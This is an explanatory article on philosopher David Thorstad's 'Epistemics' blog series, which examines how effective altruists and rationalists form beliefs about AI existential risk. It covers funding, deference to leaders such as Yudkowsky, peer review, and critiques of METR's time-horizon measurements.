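# David Thorstad's "Epistemics" series on how effective altruists and rationalists form beliefs about AI risk

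## Who David Thorstad is and what the series contains

"Epistemics" is a series of blog posts by the philosopher David Thorstad about how effective altruists form their beliefs, including the belief that artificial intelligence may cause human extinction. Thorstad started the series in April 2023 on his blog, Reflective Altruism, and published the tenth part in December 2025. Effective altruists themselves use the word "epistemics" for the practices that shape knowledge, belief and opinion within a group, such as where people publish and how much weight they give to the views of the group's best-known members.

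Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many of its members give to global health charities or work against factory farming, and part of the movement prioritizes preventing an AI catastrophe. Effective altruism overlaps with the rationalists, the community around the website LessWrong and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

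People in both groups habitually state their beliefs as credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Someone might report a 10% credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Hardly anyone can check every argument behind a number like that 10%, so most people defer at some point, which means they adopt a view because someone else holds it, without assessing the reasons themselves. Deference isn't wrong in itself (drivers defer to engineers whenever they cross a bridge), but it is only as reliable as the people one defers to.

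### A critic who shares the premises

Thorstad came to Oxford in 2020 as a research fellow at the Global Priorities Institute, a university centre that studied how to do the most good. In fall 2023 he moved to Vanderbilt University as an assistant professor of philosophy. He recalls in *Blog update* (2024) that when he arrived at Oxford, the common opinion was that a certain package of ethical views led almost inevitably to longtermism, the thesis that in a large class of decisions the best option is whatever is best for the long-term future.

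He accepts most of that package himself. In an earlier *Blog update*, Thorstad (2023) listed the views he holds or has sympathy for. They include consequentialism, which judges acts by their results alone, and totalism, on which a world is better the more wellbeing it contains in total. He also favours maximising expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choosing the act with the highest sum. He even has sympathy for fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of an enormous good can outweigh a modest good that is certain. But he doubts longtermism and the claim that humanity currently faces high levels of existential risk.

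That makes him an unusual opponent. Unlike critics who reject consequentialism, Thorstad cannot dismiss the case for working on extinction risk without examining the risk estimates, because on his own premises a large and preventable risk of extinction would matter enormously. His disagreement with effective altruists is therefore mostly about facts and evidence, and how they arrive at both.

Thorstad started the blog around the end of 2022 under the name Ineffective Altruism, which he dropped after readers found it harsher than he had intended. He estimates that most of his readers are effective altruists, many of them committed. When a reader asked why he did not post everything on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, he replied, "I'm not an effective altruist." He wanted some distance from an audience he would have to answer to there. An account unconnected to him now copies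 his posts to the Forum. His distance from the movement is not complete, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder of work on existential risk, paid for one of his papers on AI, which he acknowledges with thanks.

### The ten posts

| Part | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 April 2023 | Preview: funding, publication practices, deference |
| 2 | 19 May 2023 | The use of examples |
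| 3 | 24 June 2023 | Peer review |
| 4 | June or July 2023 | The declining role of cost-effectiveness analysis |
| 5 | 29 July 2023 | The value of cost-effectiveness analysis |
| 6 | 7 October 2023 | Extraordinary claims and the evidence for them |
| 7 | 2024 | Legitimate authority |
| 8 | 2024 | Two types of decoupling |
| 9 | Between December 2024 and December 2025 | Ironically authentic speech |
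| 10 | 26 December 2025 | The "nontrivial probability gambit" |

The first part is a set of sketches. Detailed analysis begins in *Epistemics (Part 2)*, where Thorstad (2023) takes two examples that recur in effective altruist writing on biological weapons and checks them against the specialist literature.

One is the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice*, recommended raising its budget from $1.4 million to $80 million, with more staff and the power to investigate suspected breaches. The charity Giving What We Can pointed out that the treaty's support unit has four employees and less money than an average McDonald's. Readers would naturally conclude that a modest donation could fix the problem, but Thorstad replies that the obstacle is political. States negotiated a stronger treaty from 1991 to 2001, but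 the United States rejected the draft. In 2016 they could not agree even to add a fifth person to the support unit. Industrial powers fear that inspectors would expose trade secrets and military plans. Smaller states fear that inspections would become a pretext for sanctions or war, and the invasion of Iraq gave them grounds for this fear. Thorstad wants writers to tell their readers that strengthening the treaty would cost more and succeed less often than the McDonald's comparison suggests, though he does not conclude that the effort would be wasted.

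His other case is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, in a leading paper on biological risk, wrote that the cult sought biological weapons "for the express purpose of causing extinction", and Ord wrote that it sought "the destruction of humanity". Thorstad disputes this, citing a book-length study by the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. The cult's founder, Shoko Asahara, expected to survive Armageddon with a band of followers and build the world's religious future, and the cult's doctors made plans to restore medicine afterwards. The difference matters to effective altruists because they hold that killing everyone is far worse than killing nearly everyone, since survivors can rebuild. It also affects feasibility, because a group that wants to live through its own pandemic needs a shelter or a vaccine,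 and other people could probably get one too.

The Aum case is the stronger of the two, because Millett and Snyder-Beattie made a specific claim about the cult's purpose that was wrong. Ord's wording is looser but gives readers the same impression. The fault in the treaty case is an omission, and only a partial one, since Ord does mention that the treaty has no means of verification. Thorstad infers from both cases that authors repeat examples without checking them. That is a fair guess about these two, but they are weak evidence for anything broader, because he picked cases that had gone wrong and both come from biosecurity. He suspects there are others and asks readers to send them in.

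Parts 4 and 5 concern cost-effectiveness analysis, the practice of estimating how much good each dollar does. Effective altruists built their early reputation on such estimates, and some dismissed political action because nobody could estimate its cost-effectiveness. Thorstad observes that members of the movement now promote work on the long-term future with no comparable analysis or only a very sketchy one. In Part 5 he asks whether they discovered new arguments against the method or changed their minds about old ones. If they can point to neither, critics may suspect the explanation for the shift is "sociological rather than philosophical".

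Some forum users answered Thorstad directly. One of them, smountjoy, opened the discussion by quoting that passage and admitted to being one of the people who had switched. smountjoy's best explanation was a reassessment of the old arguments, but the post also agreed with Thorstad that "the whole situation smells like motivated reasoning". It then offered a more innocent history, recounting from memory that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had once explained that he began with a narrow focus because it was tractable and widened it as he learned more. On that account, he had insisted on cost-effectiveness analysis only for practical reasons, so he had not abandoned a principle. This may well be true of Karnofsky, but it is a weaker defence of those who had used the lack of an estimate as an argument against politics.

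Another participant in the same thread defended the double standard, arguing that estimates are hopelessly uncertain in both fields, but a mistaken political campaign can do real damage, whereas a mistaken pandemic programme might at worst get rid of the flu. A third objected that AI safety work can also backfire badly, for instance by speeding up the development of the systems it is supposed to make safe. If that is right, the defence fails for AI safety, the cause that matters most here. Readers were still raising the complaint in December 2024, when one called mhendric commented on Thorstad's 2024 update. Mhendric wrote that Thorstad's published corrections to earlier calculations about existential risk had prompted no new numerical models that mhendric knew of, and asked to see any that existed.

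*Epistemics (Part 6)* (Thorstad 2023) moves from missing calculations to bold claims made on weak evidence. The two 2024 posts are about how people conduct discussions. Part 7 covers legitimate authority within the movement, and Part 8 distinguishes two types of decoupling. Rationalists use this term for considering a claim apart from its context, such as who is making it or what political use others might make of it. They tend to count this as an intellectual virtue, but critics reply that the context is sometimes part of the evidence.

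In December 2024 Thorstad announced two more posts. The first, which became Part 9, was to cover "ironic authenticity", in which an author conveys a politically sensitive message through irony, probably means it, and keeps the option of denying it. The second was to cover the declining role of global priorities research, the academic study of which problems deserve resources first, but it is not among the first ten parts. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad (2025) instead addresses a reply that longtermists often make to him. He objects to defending a doubtful claim by giving it a small probability and then relying on the size of the stakes.

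### Criticising a belief and criticising how people came to hold it

Thorstad's academic papers on AI assess arguments about AI risk, whereas the series examines how people come to believe them. In "Against the singularity hypothesis" he examines the idea that AI systems able to improve themselves will soon be hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as an ordinary person. He argues that this idea depends on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not supported, and that philosophical defences of it fail to overcome the doubts. "What power-seeking theorems do not show" addresses the argument that, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, a wide variety of artificial agents would seek power and end up permanently disempowering humanity. Several researchers have tried to establish the tendency to seek power as a mathematical theorem, and Thorstad raises five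 challenges to their results.

Some academics think these arguments deserve less attention than Thorstad gives them. In a comment on the EA Forum, he says an editor at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* rejected the power-seeking paper out of worry that publishing a rebuttal would make the arguments look like science. He also says most of his academic readers have less confidence than he does in the claims he criticises.

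The series, by contrast, is mainly about how people arrive at such claims. Discovering a fault in how someone reached a belief can remove a reason for the belief while leaving open whether it is true. Philosophers call this kind of discovery an undercutting defeater. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that a patient's mole is malignant. The laboratory then reports a malignancy, a result it gives nine times as often for malignant moles as for harmless ones. The odds of malignancy rise from 1 to 9 to 9 to 9, so the doctor's estimate rises to 50%. If the laboratory then finds that a technician tested somebody else's sample, the report is no longer evidence about this mole, and the doctor returns to 10%. She does not go to zero, because nobody has tested the mole yet and it may still be malignant. A benign result from the right sample would be a rebutting defeater, which is evidence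 that the belief is false.

Most of Thorstad's allegations in the series, if true, would weaken the evidence for a belief without showing that the belief is false. For example, if money and admiration for a few leaders helped spread the fear of AI catastrophe, then the number of clever people who share that fear is weaker evidence than it seems, but the danger could still be as large as they think.

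How much readers should lower their credence in AI risk depends on how high it was to begin with, and criticizing how people form their beliefs can't settle that. Thorstad therefore needs a second premise, which he gives in Part 10. He holds that claims such as AI posing a significant near-term existential risk are implausible from the start, and separately that nobody has offered enough evidence to overcome that implausibility. A reader who accepts only the criticism of the evidence, and who starts out thinking that machines more capable than humans would obviously be dangerous, can agree with much of the series and still worry about AI.

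The papers have a similar limit, since refuting an argument for catastrophe does not prove that catastrophe will not happen. Thorstad therefore tends to call the opposing arguments inconclusive, and he explains in the same comment that he leaves readers to settle on a probability themselves.

Thorstad sometimes disputes the claims themselves as well as how people came to believe them. In Part 2, he first shows that a claim about Aum Shinrikyo is false, then asks how it came to be repeated. When he criticizes only how people form beliefs, the criticism has more force against some believers than others. If a student reports a 10% credence because people she admires report it, learning that the movement defers too much removes most of her grounds for the number, but it gives a researcher who has worked through the power-seeking theorems line by line little reason to change his mind.

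## Funding, community leaders and deference

Thorstad opens the series by discussing money. When he wrote, effective altruists had billions of dollars in pledged funding, down from tens of billions. He names three ways that spending on this scale could distort research, but cautions that he is not yet defending these claims in full.

Thorstad's first charge is that money buys prestige. Effective altruists have set up research institutes at universities including Oxford and Cambridge, and they offered $100,000 in prizes for papers at a single conference symposium. A reader who sees a famous university's name on a paper about extinction may assume that the subject won its place there in competition with others, when a donor paid for it. The second charge is that donors change what scholars study. A research-only job on AI safety will attract people who would rather have worked on something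 else, so the number of papers on AI risk partly reflects how much money there is to write them. The third is that funding biases scholars' conclusions. Some researchers may tell funders what they want to hear, but bias can arise even if everyone is honest, because funders reward work that they find convincing.

It is hard to deny that funding biases which topics researchers study, since donors usually fund research to direct attention to a topic. Thorstad has less support for the claim that funding also biases researchers' opinions. One of his examples of lavish spending is $1.5 million in prizes for short arguments about the risks of AI, but a prize can also reward arguments against the funder's view, depending on its terms. He doesn't compare what funded and unfunded researchers conclude about the same question, which would be a proper test. His own case points the other way, since a funder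 of existential risk work paid for one of his papers, though one exception can't rule out a general tendency.

Academic work without such funding is also subject to pressure. Thorstad recalls submitting a paper saying that, under many assumptions, the value of reducing existential risk would be "far from astronomical". A referee found the claim too weak, and Thorstad strengthened it.

Employers can filter opinions too. In *Chris Leong's Shortform*, Leong discussed whether organisations that forecast AI progress should screen staff for their views on safety. An employee of Epoch, one such organisation, replied that this would create "an intellectual bubble". Leong agreed that a mix of views helps to counter bias, but thought every option had drawbacks.

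### How one judgement can look like ten

In his opening post, Thorstad also asks whom effective altruists believe. Anyone can post on the EA Forum, but members are much more likely to read and believe a few celebrities. He worries that false claims then go unchallenged, that people agree too early, and that writers begin to cite a leader's opinion as if it were a source. He also asks how it harms a community when people promote a leader they suspect is wrong.

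Thorstad doesn't spell out how deference would raise a whole community's estimate of AI risk, but one can reconstruct it. Suppose a respected researcher says there is a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Nine colleagues, who would have guessed lower, adopt her number, so no one's estimate is higher than hers yet. The problem arises when a newcomer asks all ten, hears "20%" each time, and treats the answers as independent assessments.

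Suppose the newcomer starts with odds of 1 to 16, or about 6%. Someone else started there too, studied the evidence and reached 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, so the evidence multiplied her odds by four. If a second person went from the same starting point to 20% on entirely separate evidence, the newcomer should multiply by four again, which gives even odds. A third such person would take the newcomer to 4 to 1, or 80%, even though nobody has reported more than 20%. If ten people report 20% but nine of them copied the first, the newcomer has only one independent judgement to go on and should stop at 20%.

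Hardly anyone does this sum explicitly. People more often just think that so many careful people are unlikely to be wrong. The researcher herself may think this when she sees her colleagues agree, and raise her estimate, which they then copy again. Real cases are usually less extreme, because colleagues check parts of the argument, and their trust in her is some evidence if they have seen her tested before. But copying can also add errors. *Dangers of deference*, a rationalist's list of ways deference can go wrong, includes followers copying beliefs they have mistakenly attributed to the leader.

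It is harder to say how often this happens, because Thorstad cites no survey and the anecdotes conflict. One forum user who works on measuring wellbeing reported that people often admit they can't think of an objection and then defer to GiveWell anyway. Others find the movement combative. A useful survey would ask members how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, and then whose estimates they had heard before forming their own.

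Perhaps people generally defer too little, so a deferential community is an improvement. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Inadequate Equilibria*, quotes the software developer Hal Finney, who thought that the average opinion of humanity was a better guide on most issues than his own judgement. The same chapter cites a study in which people who scored in the bottom half on a test thought they had beaten about 60% of the others, and people in the top half thought they had beaten about 70%. If we are that bad at judging our own competence, deferring should often help.

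But Finney recommended the majority view, and on AI risk effective altruists mostly defer to a minority. As *Epistemic deference* points out, a modest person tries to average the views around them, whereas a deferential person can pick one person to follow. Someone who gives up their own opinion for Yudkowsky's has deferred without becoming modest in Finney's sense. Whether this improves their beliefs depends on how reliable Yudkowsky is.

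### Yudkowsky and the Bank of Japan

Thorstad thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky is not reliable enough to deserve the trust he gets. In the opening post, Thorstad accuses him of "bombastic and inaccurate predictions" and asks why people take him so seriously when he says that humanity has lost the battle against AI and should try to die with dignity. In Part 6 of *Epistemics*, Thorstad presents a detailed case unrelated to AI.

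In a report on how machine intelligence might grow, Yudkowsky needed an estimate of economic growth in a fully developed country. He said in a footnote that he would not use Japan, because its monetary policy was "utterly deranged", by which he meant that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. A friend, whom he calls John, asked how he could know this. An ageing population, low employment among women or heavy regulation could also explain Japan's slump.

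In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky answers that he had read economics blogs and worked out which bloggers, including Scott Sumner, knew better than the Bank of Japan. He puts the stakes at "literally trillions of dollars". Less than a month after the exchange with John, the bank got a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) immediately grew by 2.3%, after trending downward. He concludes that a lack of money had kept the economy that far below capacity.

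Matthew Barnett checked this in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023), a LessWrong post that Thorstad relies on heavily. According to official data, Japan's real GDP had not been falling before 2013, except during the Great Recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and Barnett could see no clear change of trend after Kuroda arrived. The newspaper article that Yudkowsky cites as an update gives no figures for real GDP and is mostly about unemployment, where Barnett also found it hard to see an effect. Inflation stayed below the bank's 2% target until 2022, except for a jump in 2014 that Barnett attributes to a sales tax increase.

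Sumner's reply to Barnett was friendlier to Yudkowsky than Thorstad suggests, and Barnett himself did not conclude that printing money was a mistake. Thorstad quotes Sumner as saying that the new policy did boost real GDP but that the figure of trillions "seems excessive", and comments that Sumner has thrown Yudkowsky under the bus. But Sumner also said that Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky *might* be wrong. He noted that share prices had responded as if the policy was raising growth, and that unemployment fell well below its level in the previous upswing. Growth in the working-age population had also slowed sharply, so a steady growth rate was better than it looked. He still saw plenty of evidence that Yudkowsky was right and the bank's pessimists were wrong. In 2017, on Econlib, Sumner had called Yudkowsky's imaginary dialogue with a central banker "a great post".

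The cumulative loss could reach trillions of dollars. Japan's economy produced roughly $5 trillion in 2013, so operating 4% below capacity for ten years would cost about $2 trillion. Ben Bernanke, who later ran the US Federal Reserve, cited a forecast that Japanese output would be 4.6% below its potential at the end of 1999. But Yudkowsky's claim also requires that the gap lasted for many years and that tight money caused most of it. Sumner himself holds that money does not affect real output in the long run.

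Some of Barnett's readers defended Yudkowsky by saying that the bank never did enough to test his view. This defence has some support. *The New Abenomics Program* (2016), a post on an economics blog, concluded that the policy had raised spending and inflation a little, but nowhere near as much as the government wanted. It argues that the policy fell short because the expansion was too large for anyone to believe that the bank would make it permanent. The defence may save the theory, but it means Yudkowsky can't use the events of 2013 as his example, because he presented them as the rare occasion when a government tries a critic's advice and proves him right.

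So he was probably right that money was too tight, but he probably exaggerated the cost, and he was wrong about the growth figures. The last error is the most worrying because anyone could have looked up the figures.

We can't judge how often Yudkowsky is right from one case, especially since Thorstad chose it because it went badly. We would need a list of his predictions not selected by outcome. But Yudkowsky had first chosen this case as a success, and he openly calls it "cherry-picked". People normally pick their best cases, so a serious flaw in this one counts for more than a flaw in a passing remark. It is still weak evidence about his views on AI, which rest on different arguments. *Inadequate Equilibria* also mentions other mistakes, including a bet with John that Yudkowsky lost because AI performance improved faster than he expected. That mistake was about AI, but it doesn't suggest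 that he exaggerates its progress.

### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

Yudkowsky used the Japanese case to attack epistemic modesty, the view that one should hesitate to trust one's own reasoning against experts or the majority. Thorstad counts the episode as a good illustration of why modesty is valuable. Both rely too heavily on the case, because the argument in *Inadequate Equilibria* is mainly about incentives.

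Someone who thinks they have spotted a mistake in the price of Microsoft shares should assume they are wrong. Thousands of well-equipped professionals are looking for the same mistake, and whoever finds it can make a fortune by trading on it, which also corrects the price. The Bank of Japan is different because a single committee sets its policy, and the governors earn no bonus when the economy grows. An outsider who sees their error can't fix it, and can't profit from it either if share prices already reflect the bad policy. Expert mistakes can survive for years under these conditions. Ordinary evidence, such as a sound argument from economists with good records, may therefore be enough for us to believe that central bankers are wrong, even if we don't think we are cleverer than they are.

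This is a strong argument, and it doesn't depend on what Japanese GDP did in 2013. The case for trusting one's own reasoning is better still when a mistake would do little harm. Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression that ordinary light boxes had not helped, so he spent about $600 putting up 130 bright bulbs, although he could find no published study of this. She largely recovered. If the bulbs hadn't helped, he would have lost little, and he didn't need to decide first whether he knew better than her doctors.

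*Against Modesty's Bailey* goes further, arguing that a smart person's sincere belief can stop being evidence at all once you have thought enough about the question and about why that person holds the belief. Modest people also need some judgement of their own to decide whom to defer to.

But the Japanese case doesn't show which side is right. One reader of *Inadequate Equilibria* pointed out in the comments that a modest person could also have reached Yudkowsky's conclusion, by siding with the economists with good records who disagreed with the bank. Another commenter doubted that the bank had failed so obviously. From 1992 to 2007, Japan's output per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year, against 2.0% in the United States, and unemployment never rose above 5.6%.

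The argument from incentives also applies to the movement's own leaders. Nobody can make a fortune by correcting a leader's estimate of extinction risk, and the leader loses little if the estimate is wrong. Outside review might catch some of the errors that a market would, but it is weak. By Yudkowsky's own test, his readers should not assume that the community has already corrected his mistakes.

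### What insiders know about their leaders

The most careful defence of deferring to effective altruists is *Ingroup Deference*, an EA Forum essay by an economist. Its author thanks Thorstad for giving it "an epistemologist's seal of approval", but the essay isn't a reply to him. The author used to think that effective altruists should give each other's opinions no more weight than anyone else's, but now makes an exception for people who know how the community came to hold a belief.

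The essay argues that we can't trust Yudkowsky over Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, just because Zuckerberg has spent less time on the arguments for AI risk. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people cannot knowingly disagree if they start from the same probabilities, both update rationally, and both know all this about each other. If Yudkowsky and Zuckerberg differed only in information, one would have moved towards the other just from hearing what he thinks. Since neither has, they must differ in something else, and Zuckerberg's disbelief is evidence as well.

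An insider can still have an advantage, as an example in the essay shows. Half of a population are sceptics, who start with a credence of 1/3 in some claim, and half are enthusiasts, who start with 1/2. A woman does some research and then reports a credence of 1/2. She may be an enthusiast who found nothing, or a sceptic whose research raised her credence by 1/6. The research had a 1 in 10 chance of raising her credence by that much and an 8 in 10 chance of leaving it unchanged, so outsiders think she is eight times as likely to be an enthusiast. A sceptical outsider therefore raises his own credence by only a ninth of 1/6, to about 35%. But a friend who knows that she was a sceptic and that the research changed her mind can raise his credence to 50% without being immodest. If the friend knows that she was an enthusiast who found nothing, he shouldn't change his credence.

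This reasoning gives the movement's leaders little support on AI. The economist would weigh effective altruists' credences about AI catastrophe only "slightly more heavily" than other people's, because many of them were worried before anyone had done much research, and newcomers who found the worry plausible stayed while those who found it crazy left. The economist gives them significantly more weight on whether AI will cause explosive economic growth, because more of them seem to have started with ordinary views on that question and changed their minds through research. These are the economist's impressions, and an outsider without the same history with the community can't check them.

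*Effective altruism has very good epistemics* (2026) makes a bolder case, also independently of Thorstad. Its author is almost certainly Matthew Adelstein, who writes the blog Bentham's Bulldog. The post describes a blogger who recently started working for the research organisation Forethought, which lists Adelstein as a visiting scholar from February to July 2026. He used to wonder whether anyone had properly vetted the movement's main ideas, including the claim that AI is a major existential risk. Getting to know its leaders reassured him. He reports that more than a decade of full-time work went into *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill's book on longtermism, and that many smart people discuss such arguments before anyone publishes them. He is now confident that a lot of thought lies behind what MacAskill or Ord says in a talk.

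That testimony should make an outsider doubt that the leaders are careless, but it doesn't show whether they are right. Outsiders don't know who objected in private, which objections the authors failed to answer, or whether the discussions included anyone who thought the whole project mistaken. Adelstein says that crowds are wiser than individuals, but crowds work best when their members judge separately, and colleagues who have talked for years may be more like the ten people who all said 20%. Careful preparation also misses errors, as when Ord's *The Precipice* went to print with its misleading line about Aum Shinrikyo.

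Adelstein has better evidence in the movement's public record, because outsiders can check it. Effective altruists said early on that AI would matter enormously and that the world should prepare for a pandemic, and they were right about both. Anyone who dismissed them on AI a decade ago should take them more seriously now. But the prediction that AI would transform the world is much easier to confirm than the prediction that it may kill everyone, and being right about the first only modestly supports the second. Adelstein also concedes that many effective altruists hold "with extreme confidence" implausible beliefs imported from the rationalists. He doesn't name these beliefs, so it's unclear whether they include Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom.

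Leaders who want outsiders to trust their vetting could publish the objections they received and their answers. Their followers could also help. *Tools for deferring gracefully* advises people to say whom they are deferring to, and to separate what they have added from what they took from others. If the nine colleagues had done that, the newcomer would have known to count their reports as one.

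## Peer review and research published outside journals

Academics use peer review to collect objections before a work is published, and readers can benefit from it without knowing the author. In Part 3 of the series, Thorstad compares peer review with how effective altruists publish on six points. Some effective altruists publish in journals, which he welcomes, but many of the movement's central writings appeared without any comparable check.

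| | Academic journals | Much effective altruist research |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Independent, with leading scholars as editors | Blogs, podcasts and forums, often devoted to one cause |
| Timing of review | Before publication | Usually after it, in comments |
| Reviewers | Specialists who have published on the subject | Anyone who wants to comment |
| Anonymity | Authors don't know who the reviewers are | Authors usually know |
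| Power | Reviewers' reports can lead to rejection or revision | Authors can ignore reviewers |
| Decision to publish | Open until the review ends | Usually already made |

Effective altruists often show drafts to one another, and such discussions reassured Adelstein about MacAskill's work. But Thorstad points out that academics also consult colleagues and present at conferences before sending a manuscript to strangers who can block its publication.

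Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of effective altruism, came closer to the academic model by paying outsiders to review some of its reports before publication. Thorstad still finds the arrangement weak. The authors knew who the reviewers were, and the reviewers knew who was paying them, so the reviewers had reason to soften their criticism. They had even more reason when their reviews would be posted online for effective altruists to read. Thorstad had never heard of Open Philanthropy scrapping a report after bad reviews, though he allows that it may have happened.

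Publishing the reviews lets readers discount a report that was harshly reviewed, whereas journal readers seldom see what the referees wrote. Thorstad doesn't discuss this advantage.

Thorstad believes that most scholars ignore the movement's research because it skips these steps. He cites no survey, but says almost any faculty member at a leading university would agree. He also cites a critique of Conjecture, an AI safety company. The critics thought Conjecture's research fell below the standard of a workshop paper and recommended internal peer review. Conjecture called the critique "a hit piece" and declined to answer in detail. But the critics had posted it on the EA Forum, so in this case the movement's own review after publication found the fault.

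Review after publication can be slow, though. Barnett's correction of Yudkowsky's figures for Japan came out six years after the book. A referee who asked for a source on GDP might have caught the error in 2017.

### How well peer review works

Thorstad's evidence for peer review starts with a 2008 survey of researchers by Mark Ware and Michael Monkman. Of the respondents, 93% disagreed that peer review is unnecessary, 85% said it greatly helps scientific communication, and 89% said it had improved their own last published paper. However, the respondents had made their careers within this system, and the last figure excludes papers that referees kept from ever being published.

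He also cites research that compares reviewers' judgements with later publications and citations. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health had funded since 1980. A review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations. Thorstad notes that the study covers only successful applications, and that the rejected ones would probably have done worse still. David Card and Stefano DellaVigna (2020) followed nearly 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. Papers that referees recommended more strongly later received more citations.

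Citations measure influence more directly than truth, since a famous mistake can be cited thousands of times. Card and DellaVigna also found that papers by prolific authors got more citations than other papers the referees liked equally well. Perhaps the referees were harder on well-known authors, or perhaps readers cite well-known authors too readily. If readers do, citations partly measure the same deference to celebrities that Thorstad criticizes.

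Both studies suggest that specialists can tell promising work from unpromising work. But neither compares reviewed papers with similar unreviewed ones, so we can't use them to estimate how many errors referees would remove from a report on AI risk.

Referees miss some errors. In Part 2, Thorstad exposes the false claim that Aum Shinrikyo wanted to cause human extinction, which appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Health Security*. A referee for such a journal may be an expert on pathogens who knows very little about Japanese cults.

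### The 2026 debate about paying reviewers

In May 2026, Yarrow Bouchard proposed in *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts* that effective altruist organisations hire outside experts, ideally before a project starts, when mistakes are still easy to fix. She expected this to improve the research and make it more persuasive to outsiders. She wasn't replying to Thorstad, but about a week later she added a link to his post.

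Bouchard had recommended a commercial reviewing service that she thought belonged to the academic publisher Wiley, partly because of an answer from Google's Gemini. Early in the discussion, Clara Torres Latorre, a mathematician who supported the general idea, looked at the site and found no sign of Wiley or a physical address. Bouchard withdrew the recommendation and apologised. Another participant, dan.pandori, had expected such services to do worse than the language model Claude Opus 4.7. NickLaing also doubted their quality, but suggested testing them with a handful of articles.

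Torres Latorre also explained why a ten-day review sounded too good to be true. Journals usually give her 60 to 90 days to review an article, and the whole process takes at least six months and sometimes years. Reviewers in her field work unpaid and fit reviewing around teaching and research. Her last review took 10 to 15 hours, which she valued at $300 to $500. Using estimates from AI models, dan.pandori put the market price of three reviewers at $1,600 to $4,200.

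Even the higher figure is small for an organisation that spends months on a report, and finding a qualified person with a free week is probably harder than paying them.

Thorstad joined the thread to ask what organisations would do with negative reviews. He wrote that not all of the reviews Open Philanthropy commissioned were enthusiastic, and that "there wasn't always action taken". His comment partly undercuts his earlier worry that named reviewers would hold back, because some evidently didn't, but it strengthens his complaint that reviewers had no power. Bouchard agreed that commissioning reviews and then ignoring them would be pointless.

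A commenter objected on different grounds, saying that several EA organisations had spent considerable time on journals and been disappointed. Bouchard suspected that they hadn't liked hearing disagreement. The commenter disagreed, blaming the journals' slowness and the difficulty of finding relevant experts, and cited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and its "Damascus paper" on decision theory. As the commenter remembered it, MIRI concluded that getting the paper into a good journal had taken a lot of time, hardly improved it and brought little prestige.

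This is a second-hand memory of one paper, and the commenter admitted it might be wrong. But the point about speed fits what Torres Latorre described. Delay is especially harmful in AI research, where a study of current systems can be out of date before a journal publishes it.

MIRI also wanted feedback that journal reviewers don't usually provide. In an older thread, *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?*, someone writing for MIRI called good relations with academics valuable but not its main focus. When Open Philanthropy had MIRI's work reviewed, it mainly wanted to know whether the research would help make AI safe, which a referee for a philosophy journal doesn't have to consider when approving a proof.

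The commenter also asked for evidence that peer review persuades anyone, and argued that institutional gatekeepers have lost much of their power. Bouchard had no evidence beyond Thorstad's post, and conceded that she didn't know whether publishing in journals would spread the movement's ideas to a wider public.

### METR's time horizons

Bouchard's main example of avoidable error was METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced a measure called the time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take skilled people an hour. The paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

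The measure depends on knowing how long people take to complete the tasks. METR collected 2,529 hours of human attempts, but Bouchard objected that most of the longer tasks had no measured human times. She called the figures for those tasks "just guesses by the authors" and said that METR had not disclosed this until 2026.

She is right about the longer tasks. In an update to its task set, METR (2026) reported that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and that the times for the other 26 were estimates.

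She is only partly right about the disclosure. In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues wrote that they had timed people on "most of our tasks", and a later version gives the count as 148 of 169. Readers could infer from that phrase that some lengths were estimates, but not that the untimed tasks were mostly the longest ones. METR also published data on each task, which outside critics used. *How to game the METR plot* credits Kwa and colleagues for this openness, but points out that only 14 tasks had estimated lengths of one to four hours, the range in which the best models were improving in 2025.

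The missing times could distort the estimated doubling time much more over a single year than over several. Suppose the horizon doubled ten times in 70 months, or once every seven months. If METR had estimated its longest tasks to be twice as long as they are, the true number of doublings would be nine, and the doubling time would rise only to just under eight months. Over a single year, the same error would reduce three doublings to two and raise the doubling time from four months to six.

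One of the study's main authors makes a similar point in a January 2026 note (METR 2026). The author defends the long-run trend because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, but concedes that errors in the long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. The author also warns against treating any one model's horizon as precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20.

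Bouchard found a real weakness, but it doesn't justify her advice to disbelieve all of METR's research until a reliable source has verified it. The commenter who brought up MIRI thought it "low" to accuse METR of deliberate misinformation, and noted that Bouchard had not published her own objections in a peer-reviewed journal either.

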